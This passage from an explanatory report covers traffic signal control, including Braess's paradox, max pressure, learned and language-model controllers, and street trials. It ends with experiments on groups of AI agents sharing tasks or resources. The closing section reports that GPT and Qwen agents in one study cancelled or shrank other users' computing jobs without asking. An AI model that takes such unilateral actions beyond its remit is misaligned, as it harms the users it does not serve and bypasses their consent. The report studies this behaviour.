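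A shortcut now opens from C to D that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each car using it. The first driver to take it gets from A to B in 81 minutes, so others follow. Drivers stop switching when two cars use each of the three routes, and every trip then takes 92 minutes. All six drivers would be better off if the shortcut closed, but no single driver gains by avoiding it. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains that this happens because such a state, called user equilibrium, is not the best outcome for drivers as a group.

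In Braess's example, which has no signals, an added road slows every driver, but all the cars still arrive. In Smith's example, the roads stay the same, but the controller changes their capacity in response to traffic, and the network can no longer serve a demand that it could have carried. Closing the added road would fix Braess's problem, while Smith's calls for a different signal rule.

The *price of anarchy* measures how much total travel time drivers add by choosing their own routes. *Traffic jams and driver behavior archetypes* (2025) defines it as the gap between the user equilibrium and the *system optimum*, the pattern of routes with the least total travel time. Researchers often express it as a ratio. In Braess's example, the six drivers spend 552 minutes in total with the shortcut open. If they all ignored it, they would spend 498 minutes, the lowest possible total, so the ratio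 is 1.11.

The ratio can also be calculated for signals with fixed timings. Suppose the short route in the two-road example takes ten minutes and has 60 per cent of the green. Each hour's traffic takes 440 vehicle-hours when drivers choose their own routes, and would take 422 under the best assignment of drivers to the same roads and green times, a ratio of 1.04. Under equisaturation, the ratio doesn't exist, because the queue grows for as long as the demand lasts and drivers never reach an equilibrium.

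## Signal controllers that learn, and what they are rewarded for

Webster's method, max pressure and P0 are formulas that people worked out in advance. In *reinforcement learning*, a program finds its own rule by trial and error, usually in a traffic simulator. At each step the program, or *learner*, receives a description of the traffic, chooses a phase and then gets a number called the *reward*, such as minus the number of waiting vehicles. Over many steps it builds up an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward that will follow from choosing phase $a$ in situation $s$. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Toward A Thousand Lights*, use the standard form

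$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a setting between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The trained controller picks the phase with the highest estimate, so the engineer's main decision is what to reward.

A single learner for a whole city would have too many options, because twenty intersections with eight phases each already allow about a billion billion combinations. Researchers therefore usually give each intersection its own learner, but then each learner's surroundings change as its neighbors learn. For example, the learner at intersection A may find that releasing a group of cars at a certain moment works well because the light at B turns green 20 seconds later. If the learner at B then changes its timing, A's estimates become wrong although nothing at A has changed. A adjusts, which changes the arrivals at B. The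 usual proof that a learner's estimates become accurate assumes that its surroundings follow fixed rules, so it does not apply here.

### Four rewards at two intersections

Suppose A and B are signals on one-way streets. At A, 20 vehicles on the main road are waiting to continue to B, and 4 on the cross street are waiting to leave the area. At B, 20 vehicles are waiting on the road from A and 10 on a cross street. A green lets up to five vehicles through in one step, and they join the next queue immediately. In this step, B gives the green to the road from A.

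If A serves its main road, it sends five vehicles to B, replacing the five that B releases. If A serves its cross street, four vehicles leave the area and the queue on the road to B falls to 15. The table shows A's reward for each choice. The network row is based on an assumed 2,000 vehicles waiting elsewhere in the city.

| Reward for A | Main road gets green | Cross street gets green | Better choice |
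|---|---|---|---|
| Own queue: minus the vehicles waiting at A | −19 | −20 | Main road |
| Pressure, one gap for the whole intersection | −1 | −5 | Main road |
| Pressure, one gap for each movement | −9 | −5 | Cross street |
| Neighbourhood total: minus the vehicles waiting at A and B | −49 | −45 | Cross street |
| Network total | −2,049 | −2,045 | Cross street |

The own-queue reward favours the main road because it clears five vehicles from A rather than four, even though all five end up in B's queue. A learner might still discover the harm, since a full road to B would eventually hold up A's own vehicles. Suppose traffic keeps arriving on the main road, B gives the road from A only half of its green, and the road has room for 20 more vehicles. The road then fills after eight steps, and with $\gamma$ at 0.8, a loss eight steps ahead counts for only 17 per cent of its size. *A Critical Review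 of Traffic Signal Control* (2022) reports that a fixed rule that serves the longest queue has the same weakness and fails in saturated traffic, where max pressure does better.

One pressure reward, from Chen and colleagues, penalises the absolute difference between the total queue on the lanes entering an intersection and the total on the lanes leaving it. The other, from *PressLight* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019), calculates the difference for each movement separately, relative to the space on each lane, and penalises the sum of the absolute differences. The roads in the example have equal space, so the table uses plain counts. A max pressure controller chooses the phase with the highest pressure before the green, which in the example is the cross street, by 4 to 0. Both rewards instead penalise the imbalance that remains after the green. Under Chen and colleagues' reward, a vehicle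 sent to B reduces the difference by two, because it shortens a queue before A and lengthens one after it, while a vehicle that leaves the area reduces it by only one.

A neighbourhood total penalises A for the queue it creates at B, but it would miss the harm if B passed the vehicles on to a jam at a third signal. The network total includes that harm, but it gives every learner the same number, whatever that learner did. If random events elsewhere move the city's total by about 100 vehicles from step to step, A would need to try each green roughly 5,000 times to detect a difference of four vehicles.

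### The difference reward

The *difference reward* keeps the network objective and removes this noise. It is the network's result minus what the result would have been without this agent's action. Writing $G$ for the result, $a_n$ for the choice at intersection $n$ and $a_{-n}$ for the choices everywhere else,

$$D_n = G(a_n, a_{-n}) - G(\text{all red}, a_{-n}).$$

If A showed red to everyone, the city would have 2,049 waiting vehicles after the step. Compared with that total, serving the main road earns 0 and serving the cross street earns 4. The 2,000 vehicles elsewhere cancel out because they are counted on both sides of the comparison.

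The second term doesn't depend on what A does, so $D_n$ always ranks A's choices in the same order as the network's result does. Any local objective therefore serves the network if it ranks an agent's choices in the same order as the difference reward, whatever the other agents do. The own-queue reward fails this test in the example.

If the network's result $G$ is minus the sum of squared queues, the max pressure proof shows that each intersection contributes twice the pressure of its chosen phase, apart from terms that stay bounded. An all-red signal contributes nothing. Max pressure therefore maximises a difference reward for this $G$, at least while roads have room, and each controller can calculate that reward from the queues around its own intersection.

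For most other objectives, somebody has to work out what would have happened otherwise. In a simulator, that can take one extra run per learner at every step, and on a real street nobody can observe the alternative. Passing the test also doesn't ensure the best joint outcome. Two signals may be timed well for a green wave in the wrong direction, so that changing either one alone would make traffic worse and both would have to change together to improve it.

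### PressLight, Manhattan and RESCO

*PressLight* was the first well-known test of a pressure reward. Each learner received the current phase, the number of vehicles on the lanes leaving its intersection, and the number on each third of the lanes entering it. Wei and colleagues tested it on a simulated six-signal road under four traffic patterns, and on models of six real streets in the United States and China. They compared it with a fixed-time plan with random offsets, a green-wave plan, max pressure, an independent learner with a mixed local reward, and a coordinated learner that learned joint estimates for pairs of neighbouring signals.

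PressLight had the shortest average travel time in all ten tests. On Eighth Avenue in New York, with 16 signals, it averaged 223 seconds, compared with 413 for max pressure, 471 for the independent learner and 705 for the coordinated learner. The coordinated learner did worse than the independent learner in nine of the ten tests, and worse than max pressure in nine. The independent learner did better than max pressure in only five.

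Wei and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of information. On the six-signal road in heavy, steady traffic, a learner with the older reward averaged 233 seconds. Adding the counts from the lanes ahead and the position of vehicles cut this to 200, and then changing only the reward to pressure cut it to 160. When demand came in a peak instead, changing the reward cut the time by 6 per cent rather than 20.

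PressLight matched the best timing on a one-way road with steady traffic, where engineers can calculate it. The signals were 300 metres apart, and the controllers learned offsets of about 30 seconds, the time a car took to drive that distance. Without exchanging plans, they produced a green wave, and plain max pressure does not produce one.

Chen and colleagues then scaled up the idea to a model of Manhattan with 2,510 signals. Their system, *MPLight*, used a single decision rule at every intersection, trained on the experience of all of them. They estimated traffic at about 25,000 vehicles an hour by extrapolating from taxi trips, and each simulation covered 30 minutes.

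| Control in Manhattan | Average travel time | Trips finished |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 974 seconds | 1,940 |
| Max pressure | 498 seconds | 2,143 |
| PressLight | 600 seconds | 3,447 |
| Learner that combines data from several intersections | 653 seconds | 5,045 |
| Independent learner with a queue reward | 513 seconds | 6,346 |
| MPLight | 473 seconds | 6,932 |

Only MPLight beat max pressure on average travel time, by 5 per cent, but vehicles finished more trips under every learning controller than under max pressure, and three times as many under some. The averages are hard to interpret because the runs were short. About 12,600 vehicles would set out in half an hour, and even under MPLight they finished little more than half of those trips.

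Two other coordinated learners needed too much computation to run on the Manhattan network. They could run on a grid of 16 signals, but both produced longer travel times than fixed timings under all four traffic patterns. MPLight beat max pressure on that grid by 13 to 35 per cent. In Manhattan, replacing queues with pressure in the reward cut travel time by 1 to 8 per cent, depending on the learner. The design of the learner mattered more than the reward, since the independent learner with a queue reward did much better than PressLight.

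Both studies used plain max pressure, although every phase change took five seconds. Max pressure can waste much of its green time by switching too often, as the crossing with 15-second steps showed. A learning controller can discover that longer greens work better, so some of its advantage may come from avoiding this known fault rather than from better coordination.

In 2021, *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* introduced RESCO, a set of realistic test networks with shared implementations of the leading learning algorithms. Earlier algorithms performed worse when the sensors or intersection layouts differed from the idealized ones in their original tests. According to *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026), giving MPLight extra measurements made it perform worse in the RESCO comparison.

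Later results on RESCO's German networks don't settle whether coordination helps. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) found that an independent learner cut average travel time in the Ingolstadt region from 295 seconds under fixed timings to 243. In a Cologne corridor, FMA2C, which adds a layer of learners above the individual signals, did best at 88 seconds. But FMA2C usually needs 1,400 simulated training episodes, against 100 for the independent learner. Another independent learner did worse than a simple greedy rule in an Ingolstadt corridor, so the training method matters as well as the reward.

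### Does a guarantee survive learning?

Wei and colleagues argued that the best policy for their reward keeps queues bounded, but a trained program only approximates that policy. The max pressure proof requires the chosen phase's pressure to always be within a fixed amount of the highest, and training doesn't ensure this. Al Asif and colleagues conclude that the max pressure guarantee doesn't apply to a learner that has a pressure reward and picks the phases itself.

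A second approach controls the signals with a max pressure rule and lets the learner adjust part of it. Wang and colleagues did this with their switching curve, which discourages needless changes of phase. The learner tunes the weights given to vehicles at different positions on the road and the local version of the curve, which their proof does not cover. Al Asif and colleagues describe another hybrid, in which max pressure determines the order of the phases and the learner sets their lengths.

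Zhu and Tan (2026) restrict the learner further in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*. Their system, *Com-MP*, combines two max pressure rules, one based on detector counts and the other on the travel times of connected vehicles. Each rule scores every phase from 0 to 1. Every 15 seconds the learner chooses how much weight to give each rule, in steps of 0.25. The phase with the highest combined score then gets green, unless another has reached its maximum red.

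A mixture of two rules can choose a phase that neither would choose alone. If the first rule scores three phases at 1, 0.8 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 0.9 and 1, equal weights give 0.5, 0.85 and 0.5. The mixture chooses the second phase because it is nearly the best under both rules.

Zhu and Tan trained the learner on a simulation of 45 signals in Qinzhou, China, where demand rose from 11,000 to 15,000 vehicles an hour and then fell to 13,000. They then used it without further training on a network of 28 signals in Lianyungang. Each figure is the average of five random runs.

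| Control | Average delay in Qinzhou | Average delay in Lianyungang |
|---|---|---|
| Detector counts only | 193 seconds | 192 seconds |
| Connected vehicles only | 178 seconds | 172 seconds |
| Best fixed mixture | 175 seconds | Not tested |
| Com-MP trained in Qinzhou | 163 seconds | 167 seconds |
| Com-MP trained in Lianyungang | Not tested | 163 seconds |

Com-MP performed almost as well after the move, although the roads, phases and demand were all new to it. It was also less affected by faulty detectors. When detectors on 30 per cent of lanes missed half of the vehicles rather than a tenth, delay rose from about 194 to 221 seconds under the detector-based rule, but only from 164 to 168 under Com-MP. The tests compared Com-MP only with versions of max pressure, so they don't show how it compares with a learner that chooses phases directly.

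Each learner is rewarded when the queue at its own intersection shrinks and penalized, less heavily, for the vehicles still there. In the example of A and B, such a local reward favours the harmful green. Under Com-MP, however, the learner can only reweight two rules that both subtract the queue ahead, which partly makes up for the flaw in the reward.

Zhu and Tan prove that queues stay bounded for every demand in the set they define, whatever weights are chosen. They first show that the pressure of a poor mixture falls short of the best by at most a fixed amount, because each road inside the network holds a limited number of vehicles. Only the queues at the entrances have no such limit, and the choice of phase does not directly affect how fast they discharge at that moment.

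This argument seems to apply even to a controller that picks phases at random, which would also fall short by only a fixed amount in a model where every inside queue has a ceiling. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about demand, which is that some signal timing makes the entrance queues tend to fall from every possible state of the traffic. Li and Jabari's theorem for full roads relies on a similar assumption, which can fail in a jammed network. The guarantee still holds when the weights are learned, but it gives little information about whether those weights work well in heavy traffic. The simulations are better evidence for that.

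### Language models that set signals

Some recent controllers use a large language model in place of a program trained only on traffic. *LLMLight*, from 2025, gives the model a structured text description of the queues, and the model reasons about the possible phases and picks one. A 2026 extension lets agents at connected intersections share traffic information. *VLMLight* uses camera images instead of written counts.

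*VLALight* (2026) describes a model that turns images and text directly into signal actions. The paper compares it with PressLight, MPLight and the earlier language-model systems, but tests a modified version of VLMLight. The original VLMLight switched to slower, more careful reasoning when an emergency vehicle appeared. The modified version switches in response to traffic pressure instead, and uses a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, to analyse four images of the approaches. Its results may not match what the original would have achieved.

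The max pressure theorem does not cover a language model that picks phases directly, just as it does not cover other learned controllers that do so. The model could instead set the weights in a system like Com-MP, since Zhu and Tan's proof holds for any method of setting them that does not use future information. The system would then keep its formal guarantee, which would still depend on a doubtful assumption about traffic at the entrances.

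## Results from controllers installed on real streets

Most of the evidence on local signal control comes from proofs and simulations. Street trials of max pressure are few and small. Al Asif and colleagues listed three in November 2026, covering nine intersections in total. Other adaptive systems have run on many more streets, and Chinese cities now report results from over a thousand intersections.

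### Max pressure at nine intersections

All three trials used travel times or delays instead of queue lengths, which are hard to measure on a street. Mercader, Uwayid and Haddad (2020) believe the trial in *Max-pressure traffic controller based on travel times* was the first real use of max pressure. It took place at one intersection on a main road in Jerusalem, where roadside receivers timed Bluetooth devices in passing vehicles. The controller divided each road's travel time by its free-flow time, subtracted the average for the roads ahead, and allocated green time in proportion to the result. Travel time climbs steeply as a road fills, so this rule partly accounts for limited road space. Levin notes that the estimates were incomplete because some vehicles carried no Bluetooth device.

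Dixit, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *A simple crowdsourced delay-based traffic signal control*, tested a simpler rule at seven intersections in Thane and Noida in India and Bandung in Indonesia. Google Maps supplied the delays every five minutes, and a circuit board costing about 35 dollars reset the greens. If $\tau_{ij}$ is the delay of a movement, $c_{ij}$ its saturation flow, $C$ the cycle length and $L$ the lost time, phase $\phi$ gets

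$$g_\phi = \frac{\max_{(i,j)\in\phi}\,(\tau_{ij}/c_{ij})}{\sum_{\phi'}\max_{(i,j)\in\phi'}\,(\tau_{ij}/c_{ij})}\,(C-L)$$

seconds of green. Most approaches had similar lanes, so the controllers used the delays alone. On a 120-second cycle with 20 seconds lost, delays of 90 and 60 seconds would give greens of 60 and 40 seconds.

The formula approximates the time each queue needs to clear, which is the queue's average length divided by the saturation flow. The average length is the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay. The controllers had no detectors to measure arrivals, so Dixit and colleagues assumed the same arrival rate for every movement, and the rate cancels out. Two drivers who each wait 90 seconds on a side street therefore get as much green time as 30 who each wait 90 seconds on a main road. The rule also has no downstream term, so it can send vehicles into a full road, and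 it has no stability proof.

Zoabi and Haddad (2025), in *An experimental study on Max-Pressure traffic controller based on travel time delays*, used Bluetooth data at a T-intersection in Nesher, Israel. They disconnected the detectors in the road, kept the usual order of phases, and isolated the intersection from its neighbours during the experiment.

| Place | Intersections | Compared with | Result |
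|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem | 1 | Earlier data under optimized fixed timings | Travel time about 4 per cent lower |
| Thane, Noida and Bandung | 7 | Fixed timings on other days | Delay on the most improved approach 12 to 30 per cent lower at each intersection |
| Nesher | 1 | Vehicle-actuated control | Shorter queues |

In each case, the researchers who designed the controller also reported the results. The Nesher comparison had the strongest baseline, because the old controller also responded to traffic.

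The range of 12 to 30 per cent does not describe whole intersections. Delay rose on some approaches, mostly minor ones that lost green time. These carried less traffic, so total delay probably fell, but it could not be calculated because the system did not count vehicles. The trials lasted only one to seven days per intersection. In Bandung, the test days were a Friday and a Monday, and the comparison days were a Saturday and a Monday. Google's estimates were used both to set the green times and to measure the result, so an error in them could affect both.

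These trials show that a pressure rule can run on ordinary streets and improve an intersection, but they provide almost no evidence about how neighbouring controllers affect each other.

### Adaptive systems in American cities

SURTRAC, a system from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, comes closer to a test of interacting local controllers. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), each signal chooses its own phases based on arriving vehicles and its neighbours' forecast outflows. The controllers can update their plans and exchange these forecasts as often as once a second. The forecasts give each controller some of the information about its neighbours' next decisions that Lämmer and Helbing's controller lacked.

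The developers ran SURTRAC at nine intersections in the East Liberty area of Pittsburgh in 2012 and compared traffic before and after. The nine signals formed a network with several competing heavy flows, so the gains in the table cannot come from clearing one intersection while worsening traffic at the next, at least within the pilot area. But the pilot did not separate the effect of the messages between signals from that of responsive signals in general.

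The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller at the busiest intersection in Marin County. It tracks cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians, runs up to ten traffic simulations a second and chooses the best timing from a permitted set. The department's *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026) describes a system whose timings University of Michigan researchers recalculate every few weeks, rather than in real time, using GPS data from as few as 5 per cent of vehicles.

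| Place | Intersections | New control | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Liberty, Pittsburgh | 9 | SURTRAC | Travel time down 26 per cent, time idling at red lights down 40 per cent |
| San Anselmo, California | 1 | Real-time AI controller | Time in traffic down about 30 per cent |
| Farmington Hills, Michigan | 4 | Retiming from GPS data | Delay down 30 per cent, stops down 40 per cent |
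| Royal Oak, Michigan | 9 | Retiming from GPS data | Delay and stops down 20 per cent |
| Birmingham, Michigan | 34 | Retiming from GPS data | Stops down 20 to 30 per cent |

The Michigan results are about as large as the others, although the signals only got better timings. Fixed plans are often years old, so the gains measured for a new system may come from replacing an outdated plan. SCOOT's early street surveys avoided this problem by using up-to-date plans for comparison. The Michigan system costs an estimated 2,500 dollars per intersection per year, while installing detectors and real-time control can cost up to 50,000 dollars per intersection.

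*Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026) shows, in a simulated network, how much a controller's measured improvement depends on the fixed plan it is compared with. With 0.24 vehicles arriving per second, the study's performance measure, a time in seconds, averaged 3,233 under a fixed 90-second plan, 1,397 under a 60-second plan and 473 under a 40-second plan. A controller that ended greens according to how vehicles were discharging averaged about 386, an improvement of 88 per cent over the 90-second plan, 72 per cent over the 60-second plan and 18 per cent over the 40-second plan.

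### Shanghai and Beijing in 2026

The evidence for the largest deployments is less detailed. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) that Shanghai's traffic police have an AI system at more than 1,200 intersections, on 15 key roads and in five core areas. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a system at 19 intersections in Beijing's Haidian district that produces about 200 possible timing plans within 50 seconds and can lengthen a green by up to 15 seconds. The Beijing News commentary *AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) covers another system at 62 intersections in the city's Chaoyang district.

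| Place | Signals covered | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, single intersections | More than 1,200 | Average speed up 4.1 per cent |
| Shanghai, key roads | 15 roads | Average speed up 14.3 per cent |
| Shanghai, core areas | 5 areas | Average speed up 12 per cent |
| Around Changhai Hospital, Shanghai | 20 | Average speed up 13.2 per cent, traffic up 14.9 per cent |
| Sidaokou, Haidian, Beijing | 13 | Average speed up about 21 per cent, congestion index down about 19 per cent |
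| Chaoyang Road, Beijing | 29 | Stops on an off-peak round trip down from 18 or 19 to 7 or 8 |

The figures appear to come from the authorities that run these systems or the companies that work with them, and the articles do not explain how the comparison periods were chosen. Beijing Daily reports that the earlier signals in Haidian used the same timings all day, which is an easy baseline to beat.

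Shanghai's gains were about three times as large on whole roads and in whole areas as at single intersections. This could mean that coordination adds gains that local improvements miss. But the police chose the roads and areas, which may have had the most room for improvement. The system can also recommend new lane layouts, so better signals may not be the only cause.

The hospital area is more informative because both speed and traffic rose there. A drop in demand cannot explain that result, although some of the extra vehicles may have come from neighbouring streets. The police coordinated all 20 signals as a group, so the result is better evidence for area-wide control than for controllers that act alone.

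Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission*, found that adaptive signals in China's 100 most congested cities shortened trips by 11 per cent at peak hours and 8 per cent at other times. Cutting trip time by 11 per cent raises average speed by about 12 per cent, the same as the figure for Shanghai's core areas.

These street results are not evidence for learned controllers such as PressLight, which use different methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) lists several obstacles to using reinforcement learning on streets, including simplified signal phases and too little testing under changing demand. Its own controller cut delay by 11 to 32 per cent compared with optimized vehicle-actuated signals, but only in a simulation of one intersection.

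### What a before-and-after comparison can miss

A green wave on Chaoyang Road could slow the streets that cross it. Suppose each stop adds 30 seconds and 250 drivers an hour make the round trip. Eleven fewer stops each would save them 23 vehicle-hours. If 300 vehicles an hour cross the road at each of the 29 signals and wait ten seconds longer, they lose 24 vehicle-hours, and total delay rises slightly. The count of stops on the main road would not show this increase.

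Some evaluations have covered more than travel time on the main road. The Illinois Department of Transportation studied heavy side-street traffic separately when it evaluated an adaptive system at six intersections in Champaign. The Florida Department of Transportation measured delay at two critical intersections on each corridor as well as travel time along the corridor. Measuring only the road with the new signals would also miss changes in traffic on parallel streets, which drivers may leave for the faster road or use to avoid longer reds.

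Installing new signals where delays are currently worst can produce an apparent gain even if the signals do nothing. Suppose 100 identical intersections have an average delay of 60 seconds, and chance puts half of them at 50 and half at 70 in any month. If a city picks the ones at 70, their average delay will fall to 60 the next month, a drop of 14 per cent. Crash researchers can correct for this effect. The CMF Clearinghouse (2018), a federal database of road safety studies, lists a study of nine SURTRAC intersections that did so with a Bayes method, which combines a site's own record with what is normal for similar sites. A plain comparison of average speeds does not correct for this effect.

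The length of a trial also matters, because drivers take weeks or months to change their habits. In the earlier example of a short route and a wide route, a rule that divides green time in proportion to delay, as Dixit and colleagues' controllers did, always gives the short route more than half of the green time once drivers use both. The signal can then carry fewer than 2,700 vehicles an hour, although the roads could carry 3,600. A one-week trial could end before enough drivers had switched routes for anyone to notice. The Birmingham deployment ran for 18 months, long enough for many drivers to adjust, but its reported result covers only stops, which do not show whether traffic moved to other roads.

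### Stability and full roads remain untested on the street

None of the three max pressure trials tested the stability theorem. Levin judged that two used modified rules that may perform differently from the original, and the third trial isolated its intersection. Levin also points out that peak-hour demand is usually much lower than a network's capacity. At such demand, nearly any reasonable controller eventually serves every vehicle, so a trial can show differences in delay but not in the total traffic the network can carry.

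A proper test would need a connected group of signals with demand close to capacity for several hours, and queue counts from the entrances as well as inside the group. Even then, a failure could go unnoticed because the rush hour ends. In the earlier example of a crossing that switched too often, each queue grew by 120 vehicles an hour. After a two-hour peak, each would hold about 240 vehicles, which would clear during the evening. The trial would record only a long delay, even though the queues would have kept growing if the demand had continued.

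Shanghai comes closest to a street test of spillback. Around Wanhangdu Road and Yuyuan Road, queues often spilled back to the upstream intersection in heavy peak traffic. The AI system now links the upstream and downstream signals so that vehicles enter the street in batches. Xinhua reports an improvement but gives no figures for this site. The city was coordinating signals to fix a known problem, and did not test how independent controllers behave as roads fill.

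A trial planned in Minnesota could come closer to testing the original idea, because its controllers would count vehicles, as the rule in the theorem does. As of October 2024, nobody had tried max pressure on working signals in the United States, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024). The state's researchers therefore connected a real signal controller to simulated traffic, modelled on a four-way intersection in Hennepin County. The University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Smoother traffic flow through better signal timing* reports that the standard hardware ran the rule safely. After further tests with pedestrian calls and emergency vehicles, the team hopes to use max pressure on a street with three to five signals.

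## Experiments with many AI agents sharing a task or a resource

Researchers can use software to push a system to the point of collapse, which a city can't do with its traffic signals. In 2025 and 2026, several teams gave groups of AI agents a shared task or a limited resource and measured the result for the whole group. An *AI agent* in these studies is a language model that acts, for example by choosing a road or editing code, rather than only answering questions. The agents in a group are often copies of one model, so they tend to respond alike to the same information.

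### Two roads and a shared warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. All the agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A road that carries $n$ of the $N$ drivers takes $20+80n/N$ minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent chose a road for its own trip, so the objective and the authority were local. The information was mostly shared because all the agents received the same daily message.

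| Daily message | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers would see it and switch | 95 minutes |

With no message, nearly every agent changed road every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96 per cent of agents stayed on one road. They often gave as a reason that others would follow the warning, but hardly any did. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would have needed only 26, so this is not a user equilibrium. The crowding still lasted for 100 days in all ten runs.

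The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning also lengthened trips for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before choosing, its average trip time under the warning fell from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. The newer GPT-6 Luna, which reasons by default, settled on one road even with the tip alone. Language models can also reach an equilibrium, as in *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), where 40 simulated commuters reached equal travel times on two routes within 20 days.

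Variety among drivers reduced the crowding. Groups of 20 agents had 65-minute trips when five received the warning and the rest received travel times, compared with 71 minutes when none received the warning and 95 when all did. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Some people nearly always followed the warning and others nearly always went against it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

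### Nine jobs and two servers

The same researchers found a similar failure when the shared information was correct and useful. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave each of 16 agents one job to complete on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In the main experiment, A broke down and then recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable.

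By the last round, nine jobs remained. Every agent then saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of jobs completed is

$$C(m,b)=\min(m,6)+\min(b,2).$$

Sending seven requests to server A and two to server B would have completed eight jobs. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A, which completed six jobs and left B idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average. Nine agents that each independently chose A with a probability of 74 per cent would have completed 7.4 on average.

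The agents needed a reason to act differently from one another. Giving each agent a different random number in its instructions, without explaining its purpose, helped two models. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 6.0 jobs with no number, 5.1 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Gemini also completed 7.25 jobs with different numbers. Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent everything to A until the researchers added a rule that assigned some numbers to B.

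Crowding caused no loss when only six jobs remained or when the agents could try again in another round, so the loss depended on demand as well as on the agents' behaviour.

### When better models crowd each other

A more capable model can lose its advantage when many agents use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with the *minority game*, in which each player picks one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose weaker agents choose side A 60 per cent of the time, and stronger agents notice this and choose B 80 per cent of the time. If 25 of 100 agents are strong, an average of $75\times0.6+25\times0.2=50$ choose A, so neither side is more crowded on average. If 40 are strong, an average of only 44 choose A, so the strong agents' preferred side is usually more crowded and loses.

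In a small pilot with 11 players, a single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight, noisy advantage over agents running the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six the Pro agents did worse than the others. Private random numbers didn't restore the advantage, because few of the agents' choices followed them.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven very small language models compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Populations that learned and adapted overloaded the resource more often than agents that flipped weighted coins when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but did better when it could serve more than half. The coin-flipping agents had an advantage because Johnson had set their odds to match the capacity, which the language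 models did not know. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also reports that language models coordinated no better than people or simple baselines when they competed for a limited resource.

### Deadlock

A group of agents can also stop completely. *DPBench* (2026) uses a classic computing puzzle in which philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, they all wait forever for the fork on their right, much as drivers on the four full roads around a block wait for one another.

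When five agents acted at the same time without exchanging messages, the share of runs that ended in deadlock ranged from 25 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent had only local control, over its own hands. In the tests, either of two simple rules prevented deadlock. All agents could pick up forks in the same fixed order, or one agent could reverse its order. When the agents acted one at a time, four of six models avoided deadlock entirely.

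### One agent for each user

In the experiments described so far, agents had the same kind of goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people with different requests. It compared a *coordinator*, one agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. It also tested teams without messages. Each agent's objective was local in both kinds of team, and without messages much of its information was local too.

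The 77 scenarios covered four settings:

- researchers whose jobs shared a computing budget;
- programmers who wanted their changes merged before a release;
- urgent patients who needed appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- groups who ordered food or booked trips together.

The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings. The first two rows show the value of the work completed, as a share of the best possible. The third shows how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up their slot got a new one.

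| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 per cent | 30 per cent | 32 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Software release | 92 per cent | 81 per cent | 93 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Clinic | 84 per cent | 71 per cent | 74 per cent | 65 per cent |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

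The causes differed between settings. In the computing task, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, although it would annoy the users whose jobs were cancelled. In group orders, the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not yet read it.

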